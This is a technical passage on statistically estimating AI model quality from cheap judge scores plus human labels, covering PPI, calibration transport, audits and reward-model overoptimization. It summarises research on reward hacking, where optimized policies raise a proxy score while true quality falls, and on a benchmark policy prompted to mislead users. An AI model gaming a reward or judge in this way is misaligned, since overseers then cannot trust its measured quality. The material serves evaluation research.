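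If people mainly label the outputs an AI judge is least confident about, they may miss its worst mistakes. Language models are often overconfident, and a judge may be most confident about the kind of answer it scores wrongly, such as a fluent explanation with a false premise.

### Moving back towards uniform sampling

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use labels to decide how far to trust the uncertainty estimates. They define a series of rules ranging from active sampling to uniform sampling, all with the same expected number of labels. They estimate each output's squared residual from earlier labels or an initial labeled batch, calculate the variance each rule would give, and pick the rule with the smallest variance.

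They prove that in large samples the variance is no higher than with either active or uniform sampling, and lower than both if the best rule lies strictly between them. The proof requires the evaluator to locate the best rule more and more accurately as the data grow, and good estimates of the squared residuals are enough for this. Like the guarantee for PPI++, this one is for large samples. It gives little assurance for a study with 200 labels, where the evaluator has to estimate those residuals from a fraction of a small sample.

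The reasoning is also circular if the evaluator assesses the active rule with the same error estimates used to build it. The active rule always looks best by those estimates, so the search never moves towards uniform sampling. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the estimated squared residuals may be wrong by up to some total amount, and choose the rule with the smallest worst-case variance. They set the amount by cross-validation, checking each candidate value on labels left out of the fit. If the estimates predict poorly, the amount becomes large and the labelling close to uniform. They acknowledge that a badly chosen amount can push the rule too far in either direction, and the theorem does not cover this extra step.

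In an artificial example with 7,000 cases and 1,400 labels, the true errors were about twice as large in one region as in the other but were estimated to be five times as large. Active sampling did as well as 1,213 uniformly sampled labels, a loss of 13%, while the robust rule did as well as 1,491, a gain of 6.5%. If the cases were spread evenly over the range, no rule could have done much better than 1,500, because there is little to gain from choosing which cases to label when their errors differ only by a factor of two.

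On the Pew survey, Li and colleagues used a small neural network as the proxy and counted the initial batch of labels against the budget. Active sampling was clearly worse than uniform sampling when that batch was small, but became better as the batch grew. The robust rule was never worse than either, and it moved from nearly uniform sampling towards active sampling as the error estimates improved. On the census data, it outperformed both.

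Three further tests are closer to language model evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-4o annotated texts and output its confidence in each annotation, and human annotations served as gold labels. The tests estimated the share of news articles that lean right, the effect of hedging on how polite a request seems, and the share of headlines that contain misinformation. Choosing texts for human labelling in proportion to the model's reported uncertainty often gave wide intervals. The robust rule was essentially never worse than active or uniform sampling, and in some cases it was much better than both.

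Li and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to overconfidence, but the missing square root probably contributed. For a yes or no annotation such as misinformation, labelling in proportion to the chance of error gives exactly the same variance as uniform sampling, even if the stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Li and colleagues recommend a series of rules that raise the active probabilities to a power between one and zero. A power of one half supplies the square root, which may partly explain why these rules did better on the Pew data than rules that average the active and uniform probabilities.

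### Dividing a budget between the judge and people

The discussion so far assumes a fixed pool of outputs and free scores. But a judge that reasons at length or calls other tools can be expensive enough to leave less money for human labels. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate how many outputs to score and how many of those to label when both scores and labels cost money.

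Suppose people label a share p of the scored outputs at random. Each output costs the price of a score plus p times the price of a label. If M is the mean squared residual, each output contributes a variance of

Var(Y) − M + M/p

A smaller p makes outputs cheaper, so the budget covers more of them, but it raises the variance each one contributes. The best compromise minimizes the product of cost and variance, which gives

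best share = √[(price of a score / price of a label) × M / (Var(Y) − M)]

If a score costs 1% as much as a label, it is best to label about 12% of the scored answers in the example of 10,000 answers. A budget worth 200 labels then covers about 1,500 scores and 185 labels, and the estimate is as precise as one from 284 labels without the judge. If the evaluator also varies the probability of labeling by output, it is best to label 5% of the confident answers and 26% of the doubtful ones. The same budget then covers about 1,960 scores and 180 labels, and matches the precision of 483 labels without the judge. Scoring all 10,000 answers would use half the budget, and the remaining 100 labels, even if chosen well, would give only the precision of about 294. If the formula gives a probability above one for some very doubtful outputs, people label all of them.

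Having people label only some of the outputs helps when the judge's mean squared residual, M, is small and the gold labels vary a lot. If M is not clearly below the variance of the gold labels, Var(Y), the best fixed share to label is 100%, which means dropping the judge. Choosing individual outputs adds to the gain only if the judge's errors are also much larger on some outputs than on others. In simulations where the errors were uneven enough, choosing individual outputs helped even when labeling a fixed share did not. This gain is harder to get with yes-or-no labels, because a judge that is nearly always right has little variation in its errors to exploit. All of these gains shrink as the judge becomes more expensive.

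Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the plans on Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They used the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash as the gold label. The proxy was Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model trained to predict those verdicts on other pairs of models. They also used those other pairs to get the quantities needed for the plan. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the active plan needed about 40% of the budget that gold labels alone would take. Gold-labeling a fixed share of outputs achieved most of that gain. Choosing which outputs to label helped more in a version of the data that kept only the quarter with the highest stated uncertainty and the quarter with the lowest, where the active plan needed about 50% of the budget. These savings may be larger than a judge of human preferences would give, because the gold labels came from a language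 model and the proxy was trained to imitate it.

The results with human gold labels were weaker. In these tests, the evaluator first labelled 200 examples to estimate the residuals and the best plan.

- On a question-answering task, where people checked whether each answer was correct and supported by its source, both plans improved on labels alone, but choosing the outputs added little to a fixed share.
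- On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, both plans did much better than labels alone, and choosing the outputs made almost no difference.
- On Seahorse, a collection of rated summaries in several languages, both plans gained little because the judge was poor.

Better estimates of the judge's uncertainty have less room to improve results than Angelopoulos and colleagues' comparison suggests. They conclude that the further gains could be large, since an ideal plan often did much better than the real one. But the ideal plan used the judge's actual error on every output, which nobody can know without the gold label. If the information available to the judge leaves an answer equally likely to be right or wrong, even a perfect uncertainty estimate can only give a 50% chance of error.

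An evaluator who can collect only 200 labels in total has none left to allocate after an initial batch of 200. Setting a fixed share requires only two estimates, the mean squared residual and the variance of the labels, while an active plan also requires an estimate of the error for each output. Teams that keep adding models to the same benchmark can take these estimates from earlier models, as in the Arena test. If the judge's errors differ on the new model, the plan will waste some labels, but the new model's labels still keep the estimate unbiased.

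## Reusing one calibration for several models

PPI corrects the judge with labels from the policy under evaluation, so a team that tests a new version of its model every week would need a few hundred new human labels each time. It would be cheaper to label one policy's outputs, fit a calibration that maps each judge score to its expected gold label, and apply it to the judge's scores for every later version without new human labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) develops this plan and a test of whether it is safe for a given policy.

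### The error of a borrowed calibration

Let f(S) be the calibrated score, and let E_new stand for the average over everything the new policy would produce. The borrowed estimate is the average of f(S) over the new outputs. With a large pool, it misses the true average by

E_new[Y] − E_new[f(S)] = E_new[Y − f(S)]

The right-hand side is the mean residual on the new policy, so the borrowed estimate is unbiased exactly when that mean is zero. This condition is called transport. Fitting the calibration brings the mean residual to about zero on the old policy, but it doesn't ensure the same on another policy.

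Transport can fail even if the user prompts stay the same. Suppose that among answers a judge scores 0.9, the concise ones have an average gold label of 0.80 and the padded ones 0.50. If the old policy pads 10% of these answers, the calibration maps a score of 0.9 to 0.77. A new system prompt then raises the padded share to 60%, which lowers the true average to 0.62. The calibrated score is still 0.77, so the mean residual for these answers is −0.15, even though the judge scores each kind of answer as before.

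A change in how often each score occurs does not by itself bias the calibrated estimate. If the new policy earns fewer scores of 0.9 and more of 0.5, but each score still goes with the same average gold label, the average of f(S) falls by as much as the average gold label does. But policies of different quality rarely differ only in how often each score occurs. Suppose each score is the gold label plus random noise with the same variance as the labels. On average, half of the difference between two scores on the old policy is then noise, so a straight-line calibration has a slope of one half. If every answer from a new policy is 0.10 better, the scores rise by 0.10 on average, but the calibrated scores rise by only 0.05.

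A noisy judge therefore pulls the estimate for each new policy towards the old policy's average, and with a useless judge every estimate equals that average. This is why the borrowed estimate was 0.53 instead of 0.40 in the earlier example with yes-or-no verdicts. Landesberg and Narayan saw the same effect when they fitted a calibration on data with 30% positive labels and applied it to data with 51%. The resulting estimate was 0.14 too low, while the Rogan–Gladen correction was nearly unbiased.

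A calibration can transport to a policy even if it misjudges some kinds of answers, because its errors can cancel. For example, a calibration that overrates long answers and underrates short ones may still give the right average for a policy that writes both, but it would mislead anyone who used it to compare long answers with short ones.

### Fitting the calibration and testing it

The basic version of the method fits an isotonic regression of the gold label on the score. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a version that also uses response length, because AI judges often favour longer answers regardless of quality. It fits a smooth curve that predicts the gold label from score and length together, ranks the outputs by that prediction, and then fits an isotonic regression on the ranks. In the padded-answer example, a calibration that uses length would predict 0.80 for the concise answers and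 0.50 for the padded ones. Its average for the new policy would be 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.62, which is correct. This only helps with differences that the evaluator thought to include in the calibration.

The estimate adds the average cross-fitted residual of the labelled outputs, as described earlier. Landesberg and Narayan use a bootstrap to compute the interval. They draw prompts at random with replacement, refit the calibration on the labels in that draw, recompute the estimate, and repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Refitting matters because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration when labels are few. In their benchmark, the calibration accounted for about 90% of the variance with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels.

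Before relying on a calibration for a new policy, the evaluator collects gold labels for a random sample of that policy's outputs, typically 50 to 200, and tests whether the mean residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan call this an audit. If the test rejects zero, the method does not report a level, meaning an absolute value for the policy's quality. The evaluator can then refit the calibration with labels from that policy or use the labels alone. A second check, which needs no new labels, also rules out reporting a level if more than 5% of the new policy's scores lie outside the range of the labelled ones and the calibration is flat at the edge of that range.

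Refusing is not strictly necessary. Adding the audit's mean residual to the borrowed estimate turns it into PPI on the new policy, which is unbiased whether or not the calibration transports. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but prefer to refuse by default, because the correction fixes only the average. An evaluator who wants only the average could apply it every time. Applying it only after a failed test is worse, because moderate errors that the test misses would stay in the estimate.

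### Five policies on Arena prompts

The main benchmark used 4,961 English prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with a standard system prompt. The other four policies answered the same prompts.

| Policy | Difference from the base policy | Residual test |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | Different random seed | Passed |
| Premium | Larger model, Llama 3.1 405B | Passed |
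| Parallel universe | System prompt about imagining parallel universes and choosing the answer that most improves the user's life | Passed |
| Unhelpful | System prompt telling the model to confuse and mislead the user | Failed, overrated by 0.31 |

The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, which scored every answer from 0 to 100 (rescaled to 0–1). The gold labels came from GPT-5, a larger OpenAI model given the same grading instructions, which cost about 16 times as much. No people rated the answers, and Landesberg and Narayan's software documentation now describes the benchmark as "a model-reference study, not human validation". Two models from one company with the same instructions may share biases that people don't have, so the judge could agree less with human labels than with GPT-5's, and its calibration could transport less well.

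Intervals built from the raw scores contained the true average in none of the 50 repeated studies. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) examined 480 labelled base answers from the public part of the data and found that the judge's scores averaged 0.840, while the gold labels averaged 0.754. With 1,000 answers, an interval around the average score extends only about 0.008 to either side, which is too narrow to cover the 0.086 difference.

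Calibration reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023, but intervals that treated the fitted calibration as exact had coverage of only 15% to 52%. The bootstrap with the residual correction raised coverage to about 95%. A corrected rerun of the software's default intervals gave 93.9%, or 95.6% with response length included. These figures leave out the unhelpful policy. The bootstrap and default intervals therefore account properly for the small number of labels when transport holds, but they do not allow for its failure.

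The unhelpful policy's gold labels averaged 0.31 less than its calibrated scores. Landesberg and Narayan say that it still ranked last because its corrected value, about 0.48, is well below the other policies' 0.75. That can't be quite right, because its uncorrected estimate would then be 0.79, which would have ranked it first. Their explanation makes sense if 0.48 is the value before correction and the true average is near 0.17. When Sood compared 20 unhelpful answers with base answers to the same prompts, the unhelpful ones had gold labels 0.645 lower on average, which supports this reading.

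The judge's raw scores were also 0.543 lower in that comparison, so they already reflected most of the difference. Calibration seems to have made this policy's estimate worse. A likely reason is that the base policy rarely writes terrible answers. The isotonic regression is flat below the lowest labelled scores, so a terrible answer receives the same calibrated score as the worst answers in the labelled sample.

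### What the cost saving depends on

With all the prompts and labels for 5% of the base answers, the method ordered 99% of policy pairs correctly, at about one fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 label everything. The average over all sample sizes and label shares was 94%. The raw scores ordered 91% of pairs correctly without any labels, and calibration on the score alone raised this only to 92%. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful policy, which is easy to tell from the others. Including response length improved the ranking but increased the typical error of the estimated levels from 0.022 to 0.026.

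Labelling every answer is also an expensive baseline. The method cost $4.05 in total, enough for GPT-5 to label about 370 answers from each policy. If gold labels vary as much as in Sood's sample, with a standard deviation of 0.227, each policy's average would have a standard error of about 0.012. The correlation between score and gold label in that sample was only 0.39, so the method's 250 labels and all the judge's scores give a standard error of about 0.013 for the base policy. At these prices, labels alone estimate each policy's average at least as precisely, without assuming that the calibration transports from one policy to another.

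Borrowing has two advantages that this calculation leaves out, both of which depend on transport. An error in the shared calibration affects similar policies in about the same way, so most of it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one estimate from another. Human labels also usually cost far more than 16 times as much as a judge's score, so each avoided label saves more.

Sood proposes estimating how often one policy beats another instead of the quality level of each, arguing that the judge is better at ordering answers than at measuring them. The judge gave 61% of the base answers a score of exactly 0.85. The evaluator calibrates the difference between two scores to the probability that the first answer is better, then averages these probabilities over prompts. In 49 comparisons on the same prompts, the judge gave both answers the same score 23 times. Of the other 26, it picked the answer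 with the higher gold label in 22, or 85%. But it was right on all 18 that involved the unhelpful policy and only four of the remaining eight. This tiny sample provides no evidence that the judge can order answers from policies of similar quality, and the calibrated probabilities would also have to transport.

### A model that judges its own code

A smaller experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python programming exercises, with unit test results as the gold labels. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, estimated the probability that each program would pass. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the calibration on programs by GPT-4o, a larger model, and then applied it to four other policies, including GPT-4o-mini itself. GPT-4o-mini failed the residual test, as its own programs were overrated by 0.065 (p = 0.006).

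Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour outputs like its own, and warn against letting a model judge itself without an audit. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the judge could barely tell working programs from broken ones. GPT-4o's programs passed 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 80.9%, a difference of 6.5 points, so the calibrated estimate for GPT-4o-mini must have been about 87.4%, the average of the policy that supplied the labels. An almost useless judge would produce that estimate for any policy, and Landesberg and Narayan report a Youden's index of only 0.05 for code, where 0 means no information.

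The results for the other policies support the same conclusion. A deliberately buggy version of GPT-4o passed 56.0% of the time but was overrated by 28 percentage points, so its estimate was 84%, again close to GPT-4o's average. The two policies that passed the test were GPT-4o with different prompts, and their true pass rates were 87.2% and 87.4%. A constant estimate of 87.4% would also have passed for both. Isolating self-preference would require a second judge of similar skill to score the same programs. The practical advice holds under either explanation, because the calibrated estimate would have hidden the whole gap between the two models.

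### Reweighting old outputs

Some evaluators reuse the old policy's answers instead of generating new ones. They multiply each answer's quality by a weight, the new policy's probability of writing that answer divided by the old policy's. The weighted average in theory equals the new policy's average quality, but a few answers can receive nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures how many equally weighted answers would be as informative.

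In the Arena benchmark, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample size for the premium, parallel-universe and unhelpful policies. It was 26% for the clone, whose weights should all have been exactly one, so the probabilities from the model provider were unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights by making them depend on the judge's score and limiting their spread. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 99%, but the estimates ordered only 47% of policy pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing.

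The healthy figures were misleading because smoothing had made the weights nearly equal, and equal weights give the old policy's average. The weighted average can differ from that average by at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the calibrated scores. For the unhelpful policy, an effective sample size of 85% implies that the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.43. If the calibrated scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1, as Sood's data suggest, the estimate can be at most about 0.04 below the old policy's average, while the true value was at least 0.5 below it.

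Better probabilities would not solve the problem for long answers. If the tokens (words or word fragments) in the new policy's typical answer are on average 3% more likely under the new policy than under the old one, a 300-token answer is several thousand times more likely. The old policy would almost never have generated it, and reweighting cannot supply answers missing from the data. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend generating fresh answers, and their current software no longer includes reweighting.

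### How small a shift an audit can detect

An audit with few labels will catch an error of 0.31 but may miss one of 0.03. For a test at the 5% level that should detect a real shift 80% of the time, the smallest detectable shift is

(1.96 + 0.84) × (standard deviation of the residuals) / √(number of labels)

The 1.96 sets the threshold for rejecting zero, and the 0.84 is the extra distance that gives an 80% chance of crossing it. A standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic for the Arena data, since Sood's figures imply 0.227 × √(1 − 0.39²), or 0.21. With that standard deviation and 100 labels, the smallest detectable shift is 2.8 × 0.2/10 = 0.056. Detecting a shift of 0.03 takes (2.8 × 0.2/0.03)², or about 350 labels. At the ends of the recommended range, the smallest detectable shift is about 0.08 with 50 labels and 0.04 with 200. Testing four policies at once, with the stricter threshold that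 Landesberg and Narayan use, raises the smallest detectable shift with 100 labels from 0.056 to 0.067.

A policy that the calibration overrates by 0.03 would pass an audit of 100 labels about two times in three, so a pass does not prove that the calibration transports. An early web page for the software, CIMO Labs' *Causal Judge Evaluation*, nevertheless states that a pass "means your calibration is still valid". It reports an audit with 48 labels in which the interval for the mean residual ran from −0.05 to 0.06. That interval is compatible with an error of 0.05 in either direction, which is larger than many differences between competing models. The current documentation is more careful and treats a borrowed calibration as unchecked until someone audits it, and it allows for an audit to be inconclusive.

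A stricter audit would reject the calibration by default. The evaluator chooses the largest acceptable error in advance and approves the calibration only if the entire interval for the mean residual lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.03 and 90% intervals, the audit needs about 380 labels to have an 80% chance of approving a calibration that transports perfectly.

But 380 labels from the new policy are enough to estimate its average directly, without a judge, with a standard error of about 0.012. Auditing every policy this thoroughly uses up the labels that borrowing a calibration was supposed to save. Borrowing saves labels only when the evaluator skips the audit, or audits lightly, because earlier audits of similar policies found little error. This may be reasonable for a new random seed or a modest change of prompt, but it is harder to justify for a change in training that could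 alter how the model writes.

The benchmark offers little guidance on that last kind of change. Its one clear failure was a policy that had been instructed to give bad answers, not trained against the judge. Most of its answers received low scores, so both the scores and a small audit revealed the problem. Training a policy to raise the judge's score would instead favour answers that the judge overrates, and their high scores would look like an improvement. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk abstract, makes the related point that a correlation between a score and its target does not show whether the two will keep rising together under stronger optimization.

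## Estimating quality while a model is optimized against its reward score

Training a policy against a reward model moves it towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. To check whether quality is rising too, a team can estimate it at successive checkpoints (saved states of the policy). If people label a fresh random sample of the current checkpoint's outputs, the estimate is unbiased even when the score no longer correlates with quality. The only loss in that case is that the score no longer reduces the number of labels needed. If the team reuses labels from an earlier checkpoint, the estimate is off by however much the mean residual has changed since then.

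In the first worked example, the judge's scores averaged 0.80, the mean residual was −0.09 and the estimate was 0.71. Suppose that after more training the scores average 0.90, but the share of acceptable answers falls to 0.68. Fresh labels would put the mean residual near −0.22 and the estimate near 0.90 − 0.22 = 0.68. Reusing the old correction gives 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81, which shows a ten-point gain instead of a three-point loss. The interval around 0.81 doesn't reflect this error, because its width comes from the old residuals.

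Fresh labels make the estimate for each checkpoint unbiased, but the highest of many estimates will still tend to be too high. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.013, the highest will be about 0.024 too high on average. A team that picks the checkpoint with the highest estimate as its final model needs new labels to report that model's quality. Labels used to retrain the reward model also can't be used to correct its new scores, for the same reason as in the house-price example.

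### How far quality rises before it falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much for the many data points they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to generate gold preference labels. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold model's score.

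They optimized in two ways. In best-of-k selection, the policy writes k answers to a prompt and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. In reinforcement learning (RL), training changes the policy itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the outputs. This is the average, over the optimized policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. For best-of-k it is log k − (k − 1)/k, which is 1.40 for k = 10.

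With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-k: gain = d × (a − b × d)

RL: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. According to the formulas, the best-of-k gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The RL gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-k curve using data up to k = 1,000, and it also fit the data up to k = 60,000 that they checked afterward. The RL curve cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

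The proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall. Gao and colleagues set both scores to zero for the starting policy, so the mean residual there was zero, and a team that measured it only at the start would have reported the proxy score as the model's quality throughout. The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more data. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the two scores.

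Gao and colleagues also explain why independent, normally distributed noise cannot cause the decline. If the proxy score equals quality plus such noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so optimization still raises expected quality, though by less than it raises the score. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was fitted on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

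Later work has found the same pattern with other methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 preference comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-k reached rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement takes many times more data.

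In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies on the verdicts of AI judges and rated the resulting stories with a separate 32-billion-parameter gold judge. When the policy was trained on one 4-billion-parameter judge, its gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but Raychev and colleagues caution that this does not establish that it is reliable on stories from a heavily optimized policy.

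All of these studies use another model, the gold model, to measure true quality. The gold model may share weaknesses with the proxy, and true quality would then start to decline earlier than the measurements show. Human ratings provide some evidence that the decline itself is real. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that people rated summaries lower when the policy had over-optimized its reward model.

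### Correlation at the start and after training

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) checked whether reward hacking happens only when the proxy is poor. They trained agents in four simulated settings (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) with nine deliberately flawed rewards. In one traffic task, the true goal was short commutes and the proxy was high average speed. Larger models learned to stop cars on the ramp from merging, so highway traffic never had to slow down but passengers on the ramp stayed stuck.

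For each model size, Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs at two checkpoints, one from the first 1% of training and the one with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but in most cases still high, even where the agent was hacking its reward. Of the four settings they compared, only the traffic task had a negative correlation. A correlation of 0.7 from 30 runs has a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.85, so only a large drop would be detectable.

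Quality can fall during optimization even when scores and quality are highly correlated at a checkpoint, because that correlation only compares outputs from the same policy. In the 2018 data on word-overlap metrics, average scores tracked quality across systems, but scores within a system were only weakly related to the quality of individual answers. Optimization can produce the reverse, where better answers still score higher within each checkpoint, but the average score rises from one checkpoint to the next as average quality falls.

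An example of the second relationship comes from *Geometry-Aware Reinforcement Learning for 2D Irregular Nesting* (2026), which trains a program to pack irregular shapes tightly. When training used a different reward, a quick measure of packing density predicted how a run's checkpoints would rank on a much more compute-intensive test, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was −0.33 when training optimized the quick measure itself.

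*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using the correlation between the proxy and true rewards before optimization. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before RL. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's language-model experiment, which again used a larger reward model as the true reward, the base policy earned 16.4. Optimization without a penalty for moving away from the base policy reduced this to 9.2, and the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8. The paper's plots show the correlation breaking down after optimization without a penalty, a worse result than Pan and colleagues found. The two results are not directly comparable, since Laidlaw and colleagues plot single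 steps and Pan and colleagues correlate whole runs.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this definition allows the proxy and true quality to differ by any amount in places the base policy never visits, and strong optimization may reach those places.

Agreement measured before training is also a weak guide to which reward model to train on. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, and used each in turn as the ground truth for the others. A proxy's accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-k and at 0.64 with that of RL, but proxies of similar accuracy could produce very different policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and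 colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of the optimized policies. In the creative-writing study, judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict trained policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

An evaluator would most like to know the correlation between scores and human labels within a language-model policy, tracked across checkpoints. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published this, and no published work seems to have used PPI along a training run, although the literature is large and either may exist. Raychev and colleagues state that their ratings of whole policies cannot show how often the judges agreed on individual stories. For now, the effect of optimization on how many labels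 PPI saves has to be calculated rather than measured.

### How selection lowers the correlation

The following derivation is not taken from any of these studies. It assumes that quality follows the score along a straight line, with the same amount of scatter at every score:

Y = intercept + slope × S + scatter

If r is the correlation before selection, the line accounts for a variance of r² × Var(Y), and the scatter for the remaining (1 − r²) × Var(Y). Selection that uses nothing but the score changes which scores occur, but it leaves the line and the scatter as they were. Let u be the standard deviation of the scores after selection divided by the standard deviation before. The part of the variance that follows the line shrinks to r²u² × Var(Y). The new squared correlation is this part's share of the new total, which gives

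new correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Psychologists who study admission tests call this effect restriction of range. Test scores predict results poorly among admitted students because nearly all of them scored well.

To find u, suppose also that the scores are normally distributed and vary only between answers to the same prompt. The standard deviation of the highest of ten normal scores is 0.587 times that of a single score. With r = 0.7, the new correlation is

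0.7 × 0.587 / √(1 − 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.344) = 0.50

Under the earlier formula, 200 labels and 10,000 scored outputs now give an estimate as precise as one from 265 labels alone, compared with 385 before selection. The table shows the same calculation for other values of k.

| Answers per prompt (k) | KL divergence | Rise in average score, in standard deviations | Correlation | Worth of 200 labels with the score |
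|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 385 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 327 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 292 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 0.50 | 265 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 0.39 | 235 |

The loss is smaller if part of the spread in scores comes from differences in prompt difficulty, because best-of-k selects among answers to the same prompt and cannot remove differences between prompts. If half of the score's variance lies between prompts, best-of-10 lowers the correlation only to 0.63, and the 200 labels combined with the scores give about the same precision as 325 labels alone.

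Despite this drop in correlation, the score is as good a guide to quality as before, because answers with a given score have the same expected quality and the same scatter around it. The PPI++ interval is also no wider. If the labels had a standard deviation of 0.25 before selection, the margin with the score is ±0.025 both before and after, while the margin from the labels alone shrinks from ±0.035 to ±0.029 because the selected answers differ less in quality. The saving falls because there is less variation for the score to remove.

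### Optimization that leaves the correlation unchanged

RL often includes a penalty for KL divergence from the starting policy. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(t × S), where t is larger when the penalty is weaker, and rescales the results to sum to one. Aouad and colleagues, who call this exponential tilting, applied it to the same pools of 8,192 answers per prompt that they used for best-of-k. The peak gold reward depended on the amount of preference data in nearly the same way under both methods.

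The correlation can behave quite differently. The next calculation, again not from these studies, assumes that score and quality are jointly normal in the starting policy. Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a linear function gives another normal distribution with the same shape and a different centre. The averages therefore move as follows, while both variances and the covariance stay the same:

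rise in average score = t × Var(S)

rise in average quality = t × Cov(Y, S)

The correlation stays at 0.7 for every t, so 200 labels are still worth 385. At a KL divergence of 1.40, the same as for best-of-10, the average score rises by 1.67 standard deviations and average quality by 1.17, compared with 1.54 and 1.08 for best-of-10. By these measures the two methods apply almost the same amount of optimization with nearly the same benefit, but only best-of-10 lowers the correlation, to 0.5.

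The difference comes from the upper end of the scores. A normal distribution has no highest value, so reweighting can keep moving the whole distribution upwards. Real scores often have a maximum, and a real pool of answers is finite, so strong reweighting concentrates the outputs near the top and reduces their spread, much as selection does. RL in practice may not reach the ideal solution, so its correlation could follow either pattern or neither.

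Both calculations assume that the linear relationship between score and quality still holds for outputs the starting policy rarely produces. Quality therefore rises without limit in both, unlike in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The calculations show how the estimate's precision changes while the score still tracks quality, but they do not predict when it will stop doing so.

A result from Laidlaw and colleagues shows how little the starting correlation guarantees without that assumption. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

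gain in quality ≥ [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

The χ² divergence, another measure of distance between policies, is the average ratio of new to old probability over the optimized policy's outputs, minus one. For best-of-k it equals k²/(2k − 1) − 1, or 4.26 for k = 10. With normal scores and a correlation of r = 0.7, the guaranteed gain in quality from best-of-10 is (1.54 − 1.47)/0.7, or about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.08 if the straight-line relationship between score and quality holds. Liu and colleagues derive a tighter bound, which gives almost the same figure here. From best-of-12 onwards, quality could have fallen even with a correlation of 0.7.

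### What to monitor at each checkpoint

The correlation can therefore fall only because the outputs have become more alike, or stay the same even when the score has failed completely. In an invented example of the second case, the gold labels have a standard deviation of 0.25 before training and a correlation of 0.7 with the calibrated scores. During training, the policy starts producing a feature, such as a confident closing summary, that raises an answer's calibrated score by 0.3 and lowers its gold label by 0.1. The feature spreads through the outputs regardless of how good the rest of the answer is.

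| Share of answers with the trick | Change in average score | Change in true quality | Mean residual | Correlation | Standard deviation of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 10% | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 50% | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
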